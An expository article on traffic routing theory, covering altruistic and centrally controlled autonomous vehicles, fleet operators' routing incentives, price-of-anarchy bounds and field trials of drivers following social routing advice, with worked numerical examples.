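With 20% of the vehicles, the planner achieves almost two-thirds of the possible saving, and with half of them it reaches the system optimum. If it controls more than half, it can send the extra vehicles down the narrow road, which shortens the average altruistic trip too. If it controls half or fewer, all the benefit goes to people in other vehicles. Passengers in the altruistic vehicles are no worse off than before, but they could reach the station sooner by switching roads, so they may not agree to stay on the slow one.

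### Filling the slowest roads first

With more than two roads, the planner has to decide which ones its vehicles should take. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even for parallel roads with straight-line travel-time functions, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Roughgarden, who proved this, also proposed a simple rule called largest latency first:

1. Calculate the system optimum for all traffic, including the selfish drivers.
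2. Rank the routes it uses from slowest to fastest.
3. Send controlled vehicles to the slowest route until it carries its optimal traffic, then move on to the next, until no controlled vehicles are left.

The rule works because selfish drivers will fill the fast roads anyway but avoid the slow ones, so the planner's vehicles make the most difference there. On Pigou's roads, the rule gives the plan in the table above.

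A simpler rule, called SCALE, sends the same fraction of the optimal traffic down every road. A planner controlling 20% of the vehicles on Pigou's roads would send half of them down each road, and the average trip would take 54.6 minutes instead of 50.4. The vehicles sent down the narrow road don't reduce congestion, because selfish drivers would have taken that road anyway.

Researchers have proved upper limits on the ratio of total travel time to the optimum under each rule. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) gives Roughgarden's limits for largest latency first on parallel roads, which are 4 / (3 + a) for straight-line functions and 1 / a for functions of any steepness. The limit for SCALE holds on any network with straight-line functions.

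| Share controlled | Largest latency first, parallel roads, straight-line functions | Largest latency first, parallel roads, any functions | SCALE, any network, straight-line functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 5 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.06 |

Even a limit of 5 is an improvement, because without any control the ratio has no limit. In the earlier example where the narrow road takes x¹⁰⁰⁰ hours, a planner controlling 1% of the vehicles could cut the average trip from an hour to less than a minute.

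The guarantee for steep functions doesn't extend to every network. Bonifaci and colleagues constructed a family of networks in which the ratio of total travel time to the optimum grows with the size of the network, under any plan and whatever share of the vehicles the planner controls, short of all of them. These networks have many origin-destination pairs. The planner can't take control of every pair, and wherever some drivers remain selfish, their quickest route slows down other people.

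They also found a plan that, on any network, keeps total travel time no higher than the lowest possible total for 1 + √(1 − a) times as many trips, where a is the share of vehicles under control. With no vehicles under control, the factor is 2, which is the earlier result by Roughgarden and Tardos. Controlling three-quarters of the vehicles lowers it to 1.5.

### How many vehicles it takes

Pigou's example is a favorable case for the planner, because nobody uses the wide road at the user equilibrium, so even the first altruistic vehicle helps. Suppose instead that 2,000 people drive to the station. At the user equilibrium, 1,000 take each road and every trip takes an hour. If the planner sends 600 altruistic vehicles to the wide road, they replace 600 of the drivers who were using it. Those drivers switch to the narrow road, so each road still carries 1,000 vehicles and every trip still takes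 an hour.

The planner has to control more than half the traffic, which is 1,000 vehicles, to make any difference. If it controls 1,250, the narrow road carries 750 and takes 45 minutes, and the average trip falls to 54.4 minutes. If it controls 1,500, or three-quarters of the traffic, the average trip falls to the optimum of 52.5 minutes.

The same reasoning applies to any set of parallel roads. Altruistic vehicles change traffic only if the planner puts more of them on some road than the total number of vehicles that would use it at the user equilibrium. Otherwise, selfish drivers rearrange themselves until every road carries as much traffic as before. Yogeshwer Sharma and David Williamson studied the smallest share of altruistic vehicles that helps on parallel roads where travel time is a straight-line function of traffic. The best roads to target are those that selfish drivers barely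 use but that would carry much more traffic at the optimum.

This also explains why Roughgarden's limit of 4 / (3 + a) can't be lower. With 1,250 drivers, 250 of them use the wide road at the user equilibrium. A planner who controls 20% of the vehicles can only replace those 250, so trips still take 60 minutes, compared with an average of 48 at the optimum. The ratio is 1.25, which equals the limit for a 20% share.

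On more complicated networks, even calculating the threshold can be hard. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) treats each vehicle as a separate unit instead of a negligible share of a flow. It proves that finding the smallest number of altruists that makes an optimal equilibrium possible is NP-hard, even on series-parallel networks. Traffic can settle into a pattern worse than the optimum even when every vehicle is altruistic, because no vehicle can reduce total travel time by switching routes alone.

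### Choosing a lane

Altruistic vehicles could also reduce congestion through their choice of lane. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, April 2026) models a stretch of highway where an entrance and an exit are close together, so vehicles joining and leaving cross each other's paths. Drivers going straight through in the outer lane can stay there and put up with the disruption, or move to the inner lane. In the cases the study analyses, too many selfish drivers move over because they ignore the delay this causes others. Much of the problem comes from vehicles trying to leave from the inner lane. Their conflicts with vehicles moving inward cause about three times as much disruption as an ordinary merge.

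The planner therefore tells its vehicles to stay in the outer lane. Wang and colleagues proved that, in their model, this has no effect on total delay until the share of altruistic vehicles reaches one threshold. Delay then falls as the share rises, and reaches the optimum at a second threshold. In their numerical example, the thresholds were about 60% and 70% of the through vehicles in the outer lane.

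These thresholds arise for the same reason as those on Pigou's roads. The first is the share of drivers who would stay in the outer lane if everyone were selfish, and the second is the share who would stay at the optimum. Below the first threshold, each altruistic vehicle that stays lets a selfish driver move over. A highway agency could therefore control half of these vehicles in a trial, see no improvement, and wrongly conclude that the idea doesn't work.

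Vehicles may also differ in how much weight they give other people's delay. The study proves that total delay then falls in steps, with flat stretches between them. In one example with several types of vehicle, the first improvement came at about 75%, compared with about 65% when all the autonomous vehicles were alike and all the human drivers were selfish.

The proofs depend on cost functions that the researchers fitted to 415 simulations in SUMO, which models individual vehicles, and checked against 320 more. They used no measurements from a real highway, so the 60% and 70% figures are only illustrative. They also warn that the functions suit smoothly flowing traffic better than queues, where better lane choice might save the most time.

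### A network where everybody gains

On some networks, altruistic vehicles can save time even for their own passengers. In Braess's network, 4,000 selfish drivers all take the shortcut and every trip takes 80 minutes. Altruistic vehicles would avoid the shortcut and split evenly between the two old routes.

| Share of altruistic vehicles | Their trip (minutes) | Other trips (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
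|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 83 | 76 | 76.7 |
| 25% | 80 | 70 | 72.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 60 | 67.5 |
| 87.5% | 67.5 | 45 | 64.7 |

The first altruistic vehicles lose up to 5 minutes. But each one that leaves the shortcut route relieves one of the two congested links, which altruistic vehicles still use too. Once they make up more than a quarter of the traffic, their trips are shorter than when everyone was selfish. Other drivers' trips are shorter still, so each altruistic vehicle could save time by becoming selfish.

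### When altruism slows traffic down

An altruistic vehicle compares routes by adding the delay it would cause others to its own travel time. If every vehicle does this, traffic reaches the system optimum. If only some do, traffic can be slower than if all were selfish, as Brown (2020) proved in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*.

His example has three parallel roads, one of which is closed to the altruistic vehicles. The version below gives travel times in minutes, with one changed slightly so that there is only one equilibrium. It has 500 autonomous vehicles and 500 human drivers.

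| Road | Travel time (minutes) | Open to | Vehicles if all are selfish | Vehicles if the autonomous ones are altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Everyone | 0 | 500 |
| B | 6 per 100 vehicles | Everyone | 550 | 500 |
| C | 33 | Human drivers only | 450 | 0 |

If everyone is selfish, roads B and C both take 33 minutes and nobody uses A. If the autonomous vehicles are altruistic, they count both their own 33 minutes on road B and the 33 minutes of delay they cause others, for a total of 66. Road A counts as only 60, so they switch to it, but human drivers from road C then take their places on B. Human drivers save 3 minutes each, the autonomous vehicles take 27 minutes longer, and the average trip rises from 33 minutes to 45.

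Each altruistic vehicle's estimate of the benefit of leaving road B would be correct if the other drivers stayed where they were. But human drivers take its place, and they gain very little because their previous road was almost as good.

In Brown's original version, road C takes 30 minutes and the average rises from 30 to 45 minutes, a 50% increase. He proved that this is the largest possible increase for straight-line functions on series-parallel networks with one origin and one destination. For polynomials of degree d, altruism can multiply total travel time by at most 1 + d × s, where s is the smaller of the altruistic and selfish shares of traffic. The potential harm is therefore greatest when exactly half of the vehicles are altruistic.

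| Degree of the travel-time functions | Largest increase from altruism, half of vehicles altruistic | Highest price of anarchy, all vehicles selfish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 times | 1.63 |
| 3 | 2.5 times | 1.90 |
| 4 | 3 times | 2.15 |

Altruism can do more harm than selfishness here because the 4/3 theorem and its extensions cover only traffic in which everyone takes a fastest route. If 10% of the vehicles are altruistic, the largest possible increase is 10% for straight-line functions and 40% for functions of degree 4. Like the price of anarchy, these figures are worst cases and don't measure how often real networks would come close to them.

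The example relies on closing road C to autonomous vehicles. On parallel roads that everyone can use, adding altruistic vehicles never increases total travel time. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) extends this result to series-parallel networks, provided that all vehicles can use all routes and the network meets a technical condition called Braess-resistance.

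A planner who predicted how human drivers would respond could also avoid the harm by leaving the autonomous vehicles on road B, which would keep the average trip at 33 minutes. More generally, the best plan in a Stackelberg game never makes total travel time longer than it would be without control, because the planner can always give its vehicles the routes they would take if they were selfish, and the other drivers will then take the same routes as before. Brown's altruistic vehicles do harm because they treat everyone else's route as fixed.

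### When to expect help, harm or no change

City planners would want to know how altruistic vehicles would affect their own network, which they can't learn from a worst-case theorem. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) proved conditions for each outcome, assuming one origin, one destination, and travel-time functions of the same general form as the Bureau of Public Roads formula.

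Altruistic vehicles can't increase total travel time if no route ends up with more human drivers than it had when everyone was selfish. The altruistic vehicles then replace some human drivers without pushing the rest onto other routes. This is always possible on a network made of sets of parallel roads joined end to end, such as a series of river crossings with a choice of bridges at each one.

Altruism makes no difference if all routes take equally long when empty. Altruistic vehicles and selfish drivers then rank the routes in the same order, so the user equilibrium is already the system optimum.

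Their condition for harm applies when the functions are straight lines, a small share of vehicles is altruistic, and those vehicles prefer a route that nobody uses at the user equilibrium. That route takes each of them longer but reduces traffic on the other routes. Total travel time rises if the other drivers, once they have adjusted, save less time than the altruistic vehicles lose.

Yi and Wei illustrate this with Braess's network plus a direct road from start to finish. With the travel-time functions they give, every used route takes 13.89 units of time when everyone is selfish, and the empty direct road takes 18.3. An altruistic vehicle that switches to the direct road therefore travels for 4.41 units longer. It would save the others at least 4.89 units in total if they kept to their routes, but they change routes, and the actual saving is only 4.38.

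Total travel time in this example therefore rises until about 5% of the vehicles are altruistic, then falls. The increase is less than 0.1% of the total, even though Yi and Wei adjusted the direct road to produce it. With their original settings for that road, the total fell overall as the share of altruistic vehicles grew, though it stayed flat in places, as in the lane-choice study.

Coordinating the altruistic vehicles through a central controller doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Yi and Wei proved that one controller and thousands of separate altruistic vehicles reach the same equilibria if the controller also treats human drivers' routes as fixed and travel times rise at a steady or increasing rate with traffic. Predicting how human drivers will respond does protect against harm, but it requires a good model of both the network and the drivers.

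Philip Brown and Jason Marden proved that if a rule for influencing drivers doesn't depend on the network and improves traffic on some networks, it must worsen traffic on others. Colton Hill and Brown looked for a degree of altruism that balances the two risks on series-parallel networks. A vehicle with that degree of altruism would count only part of the delay it causes others when choosing a route, much as a network-aware app could.

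### Autonomous vehicles that take up less road

Autonomous vehicles might also increase the capacity of roads. If they can communicate, they can drive in platoons, which are groups with shorter gaps between vehicles than human drivers leave. Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, cite an estimate that platoons could raise capacity up to threefold. In their model, the time to drive a road is

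b + h × (human-driven vehicles + μ × autonomous vehicles)

where b is the time to drive the road when it is empty, and h is the delay from each human-driven vehicle. An autonomous vehicle causes a fraction μ of that delay. If μ is one-third, three autonomous vehicles add as much delay as one human driver.

Negar Mehr and Roberto Horowitz showed in earlier work that extra capacity can still make traffic slower if everyone routes selfishly. Suppose that the shortcut in Braess's network takes 2 minutes for every 100 human-driven cars on it. At the user equilibrium, 1,000 of the 4,000 drivers use it and every trip takes 70 minutes. If selfish autonomous cars that can form platoons only on the shortcut replace all the human-driven ones, the shortcut's capacity triples. About 2,140 cars then use it, the links at either end become more congested, and every trip takes almost 76 minutes.

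The price of anarchy can also be higher in mixed traffic. Daniel Lazar, Samuel Coogan and Ramtin Pedarsani proved that if all vehicles are selfish, it is at most

4μ / (4μ − 1)

where μ is the lowest value on any road and must be above one-quarter. The limit is 4/3 when autonomous vehicles cause as much delay as human drivers, 2 when they cause half as much, and 4 when they cause a third as much. A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean slower trips, because platoons also improve the optimum. But it does mean that selfish routing could waste more of what the new vehicles make possible.

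Part of the reason is that a planner can now choose which kind of vehicle uses each road, as well as how many. If platoons work well on a freeway and badly on a street with many junctions, autonomous vehicles should usually take the freeway and leave the street to human drivers. Selfish routing doesn't account for this, since a road's travel time is the same for both kinds of vehicle.

Kolarich and Mehr adapted the SCALE rule to mixed traffic. The planner calculates the optimal total traffic on each road, then sends autonomous vehicles down it in proportion to their share of all vehicles. If 30% of all vehicles are autonomous, the planner sends each road enough autonomous vehicles to make up 30% of its optimal total. Kolarich and Mehr proved a limit on the price of anarchy under this rule for any network with straight-line functions. Earlier work on routing autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic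 had covered only parallel roads. A planner might do better by putting autonomous vehicles where platoons help most, which this rule doesn't try to do.

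## How will company-owned fleets choose routes?

A company that runs thousands of vehicles has a reason to avoid causing some of the congestion that individual drivers ignore, because its vehicles delay one another, but not to avoid delaying anyone else. A self-interested fleet, which one operator routes to serve its own objective, therefore falls between selfish drivers and altruistic vehicles. In simple models, an operator that minimises its vehicles' total travel time usually reduces congestion. An operator that wants as many customers as possible may do better by making travel times unpredictable.

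Nearly all the evidence is theoretical. Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, note that even in Los Angeles and Beijing, autonomous cars are still too rare to influence routing much. But the theory could also apply to a navigation app that planned its users' routes together, if they followed its advice.

### A fleet with half the traffic

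Suppose 500 of the 1,000 drivers on Pigou's roads become passengers of one fleet, whose operator minimises the passengers' total travel time. The other 500 take the narrow road, as before. If the whole fleet also took the narrow road, every trip would take 60 minutes.

Each car on the narrow road delays every other car there by 3.6 seconds. When all 500 fleet cars are on that road, each one delays the rest of the fleet by about 30 minutes in total. The operator adds this delay to the 60-minute trip, so it counts 90 minutes for the narrow road and 60 for the wide one. It moves cars to the wide road until the two figures are equal, which happens when half the fleet has moved. A trip on the narrow road then takes 45 minutes and delays the rest of the fleet by a total of 15 minutes.

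The fleet's passengers now average 52.5 minutes, and everyone else takes 45. The overall average is 48.75 minutes, compared with 45 at the system optimum. An altruistic operator with the same 500 cars would reach the optimum by sending them all to the wide road. The self-interested operator sends only half of them there because it ignores the delay its cars on the narrow road cause the 500 drivers outside the fleet, which is a combined 30 minutes per car.

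On these roads, the operator sends half of its cars each way whatever the size of the fleet.

| Fleet's share of traffic | Average fleet trip (minutes) | Other trips (minutes) | Average for everyone (minutes) | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.9 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 2% |
| 10% | 58.5 | 57 | 57.2 | 19% |
| 20% | 57 | 54 | 54.6 | 36% |
| 50% | 52.5 | 45 | 48.75 | 75% |
| 100% | 45 | – | 45 | 100% |

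This helps traffic but could lose the company customers. If the fleet carries half the traffic, a passenger on the wide road could save almost 15 minutes by leaving the fleet and driving down the narrow road. Taking turns on the wide road doesn't solve the problem, because the fleet's routing shortens its own passengers' trips by an average of only 7.5 minutes, and everyone else's by 15.

### More operators, and fleets that do harm

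Game theorists call this an atomic splittable routing game. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018) defines it as a game in which each of a finite number of players divides its traffic among the available links to minimise its own cost, and the cost of using a link depends on the total traffic on it. Ariel Orda, Raphael Rom and Nahum Shimkin studied such games for users of a communication network in 1993. They proved that games on parallel links have only one equilibrium under reasonable conditions, but that games on more complicated networks can have several.

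*When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) derives the equilibrium on Pigou's roads when fleets carry all the traffic. With n fleets of equal size, n / (n + 1) of the cars take the narrow road.

| Number of equal fleets | Share on the narrow road | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 |
| 2 | 67% | 46.7 |
| 4 | 80% | 50.4 |
| 10 | 91% | 55.0 |
| Very many | 100% | 60 |

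As the number of companies grows, more of the delay each company causes falls on other companies' customers, and traffic gets closer to the user equilibrium. On these roads, a monopoly would be best for travel times, though probably not for fares.

A large operator can also make traffic worse than it would be if everyone drove selfishly. Roberto Cominetti, José Correa and Nicolás Stier-Moses gave examples in *The impact of oligopolistic competition in networks* (2009). They proved that total travel time is at most 3/2 of the optimum when travel times rise linearly with traffic, compared with 4/3 when drivers choose their own routes. The harm can't occur if the operators are all the same size and serve the same trips. Umang Bhaskar, Lisa Fleischer and Chien-Chung Huang later ruled it out on series-parallel networks where all traffic has the same origin and destination and can use every road.

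Like altruistic vehicles, a company-owned fleet can do harm in Brown's three-road network. Suppose one operator runs the 500 autonomous vehicles, which still can't use road C, perhaps because a regulator has barred them from it. If every vehicle takes its own fastest route, all trips take 33 minutes.

When all its cars are on road B, the operator counts each trip there as 63 minutes, made up of 33 minutes of driving and 30 minutes of delay to the rest of the fleet, at 3.6 seconds per car. Road A takes 60 minutes, so the operator moves some cars there. Human drivers again take their places, and road B stays as slow as before. At equilibrium, 50 fleet cars are on road A and 450 are on road B. The fleet's average trip rises from 33 minutes to 35.7, and nobody else gains.

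A real company would probably notice the mistake, since all the harm falls on its own passengers. It has less reason to change its routing when the harm falls on other people.

### Making traffic unpredictable to win customers

Operators may care more about how many customers they have than about travel time. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, imagine a future in which people own self-driving cars. Each day, they either drive the car themselves or hand it over to an operator that picks the route.

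People differ in how much they mind being driven. Ten minutes as a passenger is as tolerable as 7 minutes at the wheel for someone with a "discount factor" of 0.7, and as 13 minutes for someone with a factor of 1.3. People join the fleet if its average travel time, multiplied by their factor, is lower than the time they expect to spend driving themselves on the fastest route.

If everyone's factor is below 1, the operator can win the whole market by choosing the routes drivers would have chosen themselves. It may even be able to achieve the system optimum. In one of the paper's examples, scaled to minutes, two roads take 40 and 50 minutes at the optimum, with half the traffic on each. If half the customers have a factor of 0.8, the operator can always send them down the slow road, because 50 minutes as a passenger feels like 40 at the wheel. The other half, who don't mind whether they ride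 or drive, get the fast road, so nobody has a reason to leave the service.

This doesn't work for people with factors above 1, because under any fixed pattern of routes they can drive themselves on the fastest road and avoid the part they dislike. To attract them, the operator has to make driving worse.

Suppose two identical roads each take 20 minutes when empty and 40 when they carry all the traffic, so every trip takes 30 minutes if traffic splits evenly. Ninety percent of drivers have a factor of 0.7, and the other 10% have a factor of 1.3. Each morning, the operator picks a road at random and sends the 90% down it, where the trip takes 38 minutes. It sends the reluctant 10% down the other road, where the trip takes 22.

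| Customers | Trip with the fleet (minutes) | Equivalent time at the wheel (minutes) | Expected trip if they drive (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic 90% | 38 | 26.6 | 30 |
| Reluctant 10% | 22 | 28.6 | 30 |

Anyone who leaves the fleet has to guess which road will be slow and averages 30 minutes. Everyone therefore stays, although the average trip now takes 36.4 minutes, 21% longer than with an even split.

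Driving is worse still for people who have to arrive on time. If being a minute late is twice as bad as being a minute early, it makes sense for them to allow 38 minutes every day and arrive 16 minutes early on half of those days. Allowing 38 minutes would make sense whenever the chance of a slow day was above one-third.

Jamróz and colleagues also describe how the operator could reach this position. It first copies the routes people already use, which is enough to attract the enthusiastic 90%. It then sends all of them down one randomly chosen road each day, so that independent drivers face trips of either 21 or 39 minutes. Finally, it offers those drivers a place on the quicker road.

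The strategy depends on drivers not knowing which road is quick that morning. If an app showed them, anyone could drive that road in about 22 minutes. Both groups would do better that way than with the fleet, so customers would start to leave. Live traffic data already provide much of this information, although they can't show a jam before the cars that cause it have set out. The example also assumes that the operator knows how each customer feels about being driven, and that no rival offers the enthusiastic customers a better trip.

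### Two fleets competing for the same drivers

Jamróz and colleagues tested random routing with rival fleets in simulations published in July 2026. They put 200 drivers on two identical roads for 300 days. Each road took 5 minutes to drive when empty, 10 with half the drivers on it and 25 with all of them. The average discount factor was about 0.7. People could prefer one fleet to another.

Each day, the fleets offered every driver an average travel time, and drivers chose between the fleets and driving themselves. Drivers trusted a fleet less if their trips took longer than it had promised. Some fleets divided their cars evenly between the roads, which is the system optimum here. Others picked a road at random and sent as many of their cars onto it as they could without losing customers.

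With only one fleet in the market, random routing won more customers than even splitting. A refined version of random routing did even better by giving each customer only as many fast trips as were needed to keep them. Promising half the achievable travel time also helped, and this advantage lasted for fleets that routed randomly.

When two fleets competed, random routing did slightly better than even splitting against a rival that split evenly, but not always against a rival that also randomised. A fleet that kept splitting evenly couldn't stay competitive with one that randomised, so competing fleets still had an incentive to randomise. Average travel times became longer and more variable.

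The fleets again knew every driver's discount factor, an advantage real companies wouldn't have. In this imagined market, their only income is a payment per user, funded by traffic taxes. When about half of a fleet's score depended on average travel time across all traffic, an even split became competitive again. Random routing also did better in a smaller SUMO test with 150 vehicles and two roads with stop signs.

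### Cars that learn their own routes

Instead of calculating routes from a formula, an operator could let its vehicles learn them by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 1,035 vehicles on the streets of Ingolstadt, Germany, and 523 on those of Provins, France.

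Human drivers first chose among four routes per trip for 300 simulated days, until their habits settled. In the main Ingolstadt experiment, autonomous cars then replaced 40% of them and spent 10,000 simulated days learning which routes to take. In one version, each car learned only to shorten its own trip, while in the others it also gave some weight to the delay it caused everyone else. The researchers measured that delay by rerunning the same day without the car.

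The table shows how average travel times in Ingolstadt changed from before the autonomous cars arrived.

| Vehicles | Others' delay ignored | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 1.7% longer | 1.1% longer | About 1.0% longer |
| Autonomous | 3.7% shorter | 3.8% shorter | About 2.5% shorter |
| All | 0.5% shorter | 0.9% shorter | About 0.4% shorter |

Selfish autonomous cars saved time partly by slowing human drivers. When the autonomous cars gave a small weight to other people's delay, that harm fell by about a third and the autonomous cars were no slower. Psarou and colleagues say they were even faster, but the difference is 0.05 percentage points, and results for autonomous cars varied by about 0.7 points between repetitions.

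Doubling the weight more than cancelled the overall gain. This is odd, because giving more weight to other people's delay should reduce total travel time if everyone else keeps to their habits. The simulated human drivers did keep to theirs, so unlike the drivers in Brown's example, they can't have taken the places that the considerate cars gave up. It is more likely that the cars learned less well, because the delay to a thousand other vehicles is a much noisier signal than one car's own travel time.

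The percentages are also a limited guide to a real city, because the paper kept human drivers' habits fixed, while real drivers who lost time would look for other routes. Each car learned separately, despite the word "collective" in the paper's title, so the cars weren't a fleet that minimised its total time.

An operator running such a system would have to decide whose trips to lengthen. When the researchers applied the weight only to the 10% of autonomous cars whose routes mattered most, those cars' trips became 0.2% longer and the other autonomous cars' trips 4.2% shorter.

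Learning can also fail on much simpler networks. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 vehicles on two roads, where everyone did best if they all took the shorter one. A single autonomous car learned this quickly. When ten learned at once, only two of the algorithms tested found the best road within 8,000 simulated days, because each car was adapting to nine others whose route choices were still changing. A company could train its cars in a simulator before putting them on the road, but the researchers argue that current simulators don't reproduce human route choice well enough.

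### Finding a fleet in traffic counts

A city might want to know what a fleet is doing without relying on the company's word. In *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, Jamróz and Kucharski (2025) asked whether a city could work out how many fleet cars are on each route from counts that don't distinguish them from other traffic.

For example, suppose a city counts 750 cars on Pigou's narrow road, which takes 45 minutes, and 250 on the wide one, which takes 60. The city knows that 500 of the 1,000 cars belong to a fleet that minimises its own total travel time. The operator would use both roads only if adding a car to the narrow road delayed the fleet's other cars there by a total of 15 minutes, the difference between the two travel times. Each added car delays every other car on that road by 3.6 seconds, so the fleet must have 250 cars on the narrow road and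 its other 250 on the wide one.

Jamróz and Kucharski proved that if the fleet gives its own travel time more weight than other people's, at most one division of the traffic fits the counts. The theorem also covers fleets that try to slow human drivers down. It requires travel times to respond to traffic in a regular way, which the usual travel-time functions do in most cases.

The method doesn't work for a fleet that minimises everyone's total travel time. Such a fleet adjusts its routes to those of the human drivers, so the totals can match the system optimum under many different divisions of the traffic. This limitation matters less because a city has less reason to look for a fleet that is helping.

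The larger limitation is that the city must already know a lot, including the fleet's size, its objective and the travel-time function of every road. Companies are unlikely to volunteer their objective, and one with something to hide could misstate it. The method also assumes that the fleet responds to each day's human traffic without planning ahead, and it doesn't identify individual cars. Nobody has yet shown that it works with real traffic counts, where errors in the travel-time functions could easily look like fleet activity.

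### Can competition lead to the best routes?

In the earlier table, adding fleets to Pigou's roads made trips longer. Geffner and colleagues found nearly the opposite when the same companies face each other every day. If there are enough companies and none is too large, they can sustain the system optimum out of self-interest.

Every company starts by sending half of its cars down each road, and rotates them so that each passenger averages 45 minutes. Passengers can override the advice and use the narrow road, which takes only 30 minutes. If enough of them do this to noticeably affect traffic, or if a company sends too many cars down the narrow road, all the companies switch to their selfish routes for a number of days and then return to the even split.

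The threat works only if selfish routing makes the narrow road slow enough. With four equal companies, the narrow road takes 48 minutes during the retaliation, which is worse than the 45-minute average that people get by cooperating. The retaliation has to last 12 days to outweigh the benefit of cheating for one day. With two companies, the narrow road takes only 40 minutes even when both route selfishly. A passenger who took it every day would always do better than 45 minutes, so the threat wouldn't deter anyone.

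A monopoly has the same problem. Its best response to passengers who override its advice is still to keep the narrow road as clear as it can. It could deter them by crowding that road on purpose, but this would punish all its customers. Geffner and colleagues rule out such "collective punishments", in which a company makes every company, including itself, worse off. They argue that nobody would believe the threat.

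Under this restriction, companies can achieve the optimum if each has less than a quarter of the traffic, but not if there are only two companies or if one has more than half. These limits apply to Pigou's roads, and the researchers conjecture that other networks have similar ones. Companies and passengers must also care enough about future trips to give up a faster one today. Even then, the theorem shows only that suitable strategies exist. Routing selfishly every day is also an equilibrium, so companies could do that instead.

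*Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (October 2026) leaves out such threats. In its model, each platform minimises the total travel time of a fixed group of users on a single day. It can recommend a slower route only if users would expect to save no more than a set tolerance by ignoring the advice.

Its example is equivalent to Braess's network with 6,000 cars. Every trip takes 90 minutes at the user equilibrium and 75 at the system optimum, where no one uses the shortcut. The table gives the average trip time in minutes when platforms of equal size share all the drivers.

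| Platforms | Users tolerate 3 minutes | Users tolerate 15 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.8 | About 75 |
| 4 | 85.8 | 79.2 |
| 8 | 85.8 | 83.3 |

If users tolerate routes at most 3 minutes slower than the fastest, their impatience is the limit, and the number of platforms makes no difference. A tolerance of 15 minutes is enough to allow the optimum, because at the optimum a driver on one of the old routes could save exactly 15 minutes by taking the shortcut. Two platforms reach the optimum, but four or eight don't, however patient their users are. With four or eight, each platform still gains by sending some of its users over the shortcut, since most of the resulting delay falls on other platforms' users.

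The models reach different conclusions about competition largely because they assume different things about companies and customers.

| Model | What an operator wants | What a customer can do | Effect of more operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* | Least total time for its users on one day | Ignore the advice | Longer trips in the example |
| Geffner and colleagues | Least total time for its passengers over many days | Ignore the advice | Can make the optimum possible |
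| Jamróz and colleagues | The most customers | Switch to a rival or drive | Mixed; random routing can still pay |

In the first two models, operators compete for road space but never lose customers to one another. In the third model they can, as in a real market, but it leaves out fares and waiting times, which probably matter more to most people than a few minutes on the road. If so, a company could send its passengers by a slower route and keep them with a discount. The company would pay for the discount, while much of the time saved would go to its rivals' customers.

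## Will people accept a slower route for the sake of others?

Most drivers say they would give up a few minutes to help other people, but fewer do so on real trips. Social routing advice is a suggestion to take a route that is slower for the driver but better for traffic as a whole. In small field trials in three cities, drivers followed such advice from an app 31 to 62% of the time. The extra minutes are the driver's time sacrifice, and compliance is the share of people who follow the advice.

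### Why each driver would rather leave the detour to others

If the 1,000 drivers on Pigou's roads take turns, with 500 of them on the wide road each day, they average 45 minutes instead of 60. But a driver who always takes the narrow road gets there in 30 minutes every day. If many drivers refuse their turn, the rest have to take the wide road more often to keep 500 cars on it.

| Share of drivers taking turns | Days each spends on the wide road | Their average trip (minutes) | Trip for those who refuse (minutes) |
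|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 46.7 | 30 |
| 80% | 63% | 48.8 | 30 |
| 60% | 83% | 55 | 30 |
| 50% | 100% | 60 | 30 |

Taking a slower route for the sake of others is a social dilemma. All drivers are better off if everyone cooperates than if no one does, but each gains by leaving the cooperation to others. *Give and take* (Szep, van den Berg and colleagues, 2023) describes how a scheme that relies on such cooperation could collapse. Participants who tire of making sacrifices drop out, which increases the burden on those who remain and makes them more likely to leave too.

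How quickly this would happen depends on how much people care about anything besides their own travel time.

### What commuters said and what they did

Van Essen and colleagues, who also modelled rush-hour traffic in Twente, asked 211 car commuters in 2016 to imagine a 28-minute drive to work. A message from the road authority suggested a similar route that took 3 or 7 minutes longer but would reduce congestion, improve safety or cut emissions. Each person saw one of four kinds of message:

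- a plain recommendation, without travel times
- a "nudge", which listed the slower route first and stressed its advantages
- the facts about both routes, plus the share of other drivers who chose the slower one
- an explanation of why the driver's choice mattered, with the facts about both routes and a recommendation

The plain recommendation worked worst. People were also more willing to take shorter detours than longer ones, and more willing to take them to reduce congestion than to improve safety or cut emissions.

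In early 2017, the researchers tested the plain recommendation and the explanation on real trips. For five weeks, 28 commuters received a phone message 15 minutes before they usually left for work. It recommended the slower route on two days a week and the usual route on the others. The detours took between 2 and 7 minutes.

| Situation | Share choosing the slower route |
|---|---|
| Survey, imagined commute | 57% |
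| Field participants, asked beforehand about their own commute | 41% |
| Field participants, actual trips | 31% |

The survey figure covers only the two messages used in the field and only detours to reduce congestion, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Much of the gap appears before anyone drives. People who pictured their own commute were less willing to take a detour than those who imagined a generic one, perhaps because they already had an opinion of the alternative road.

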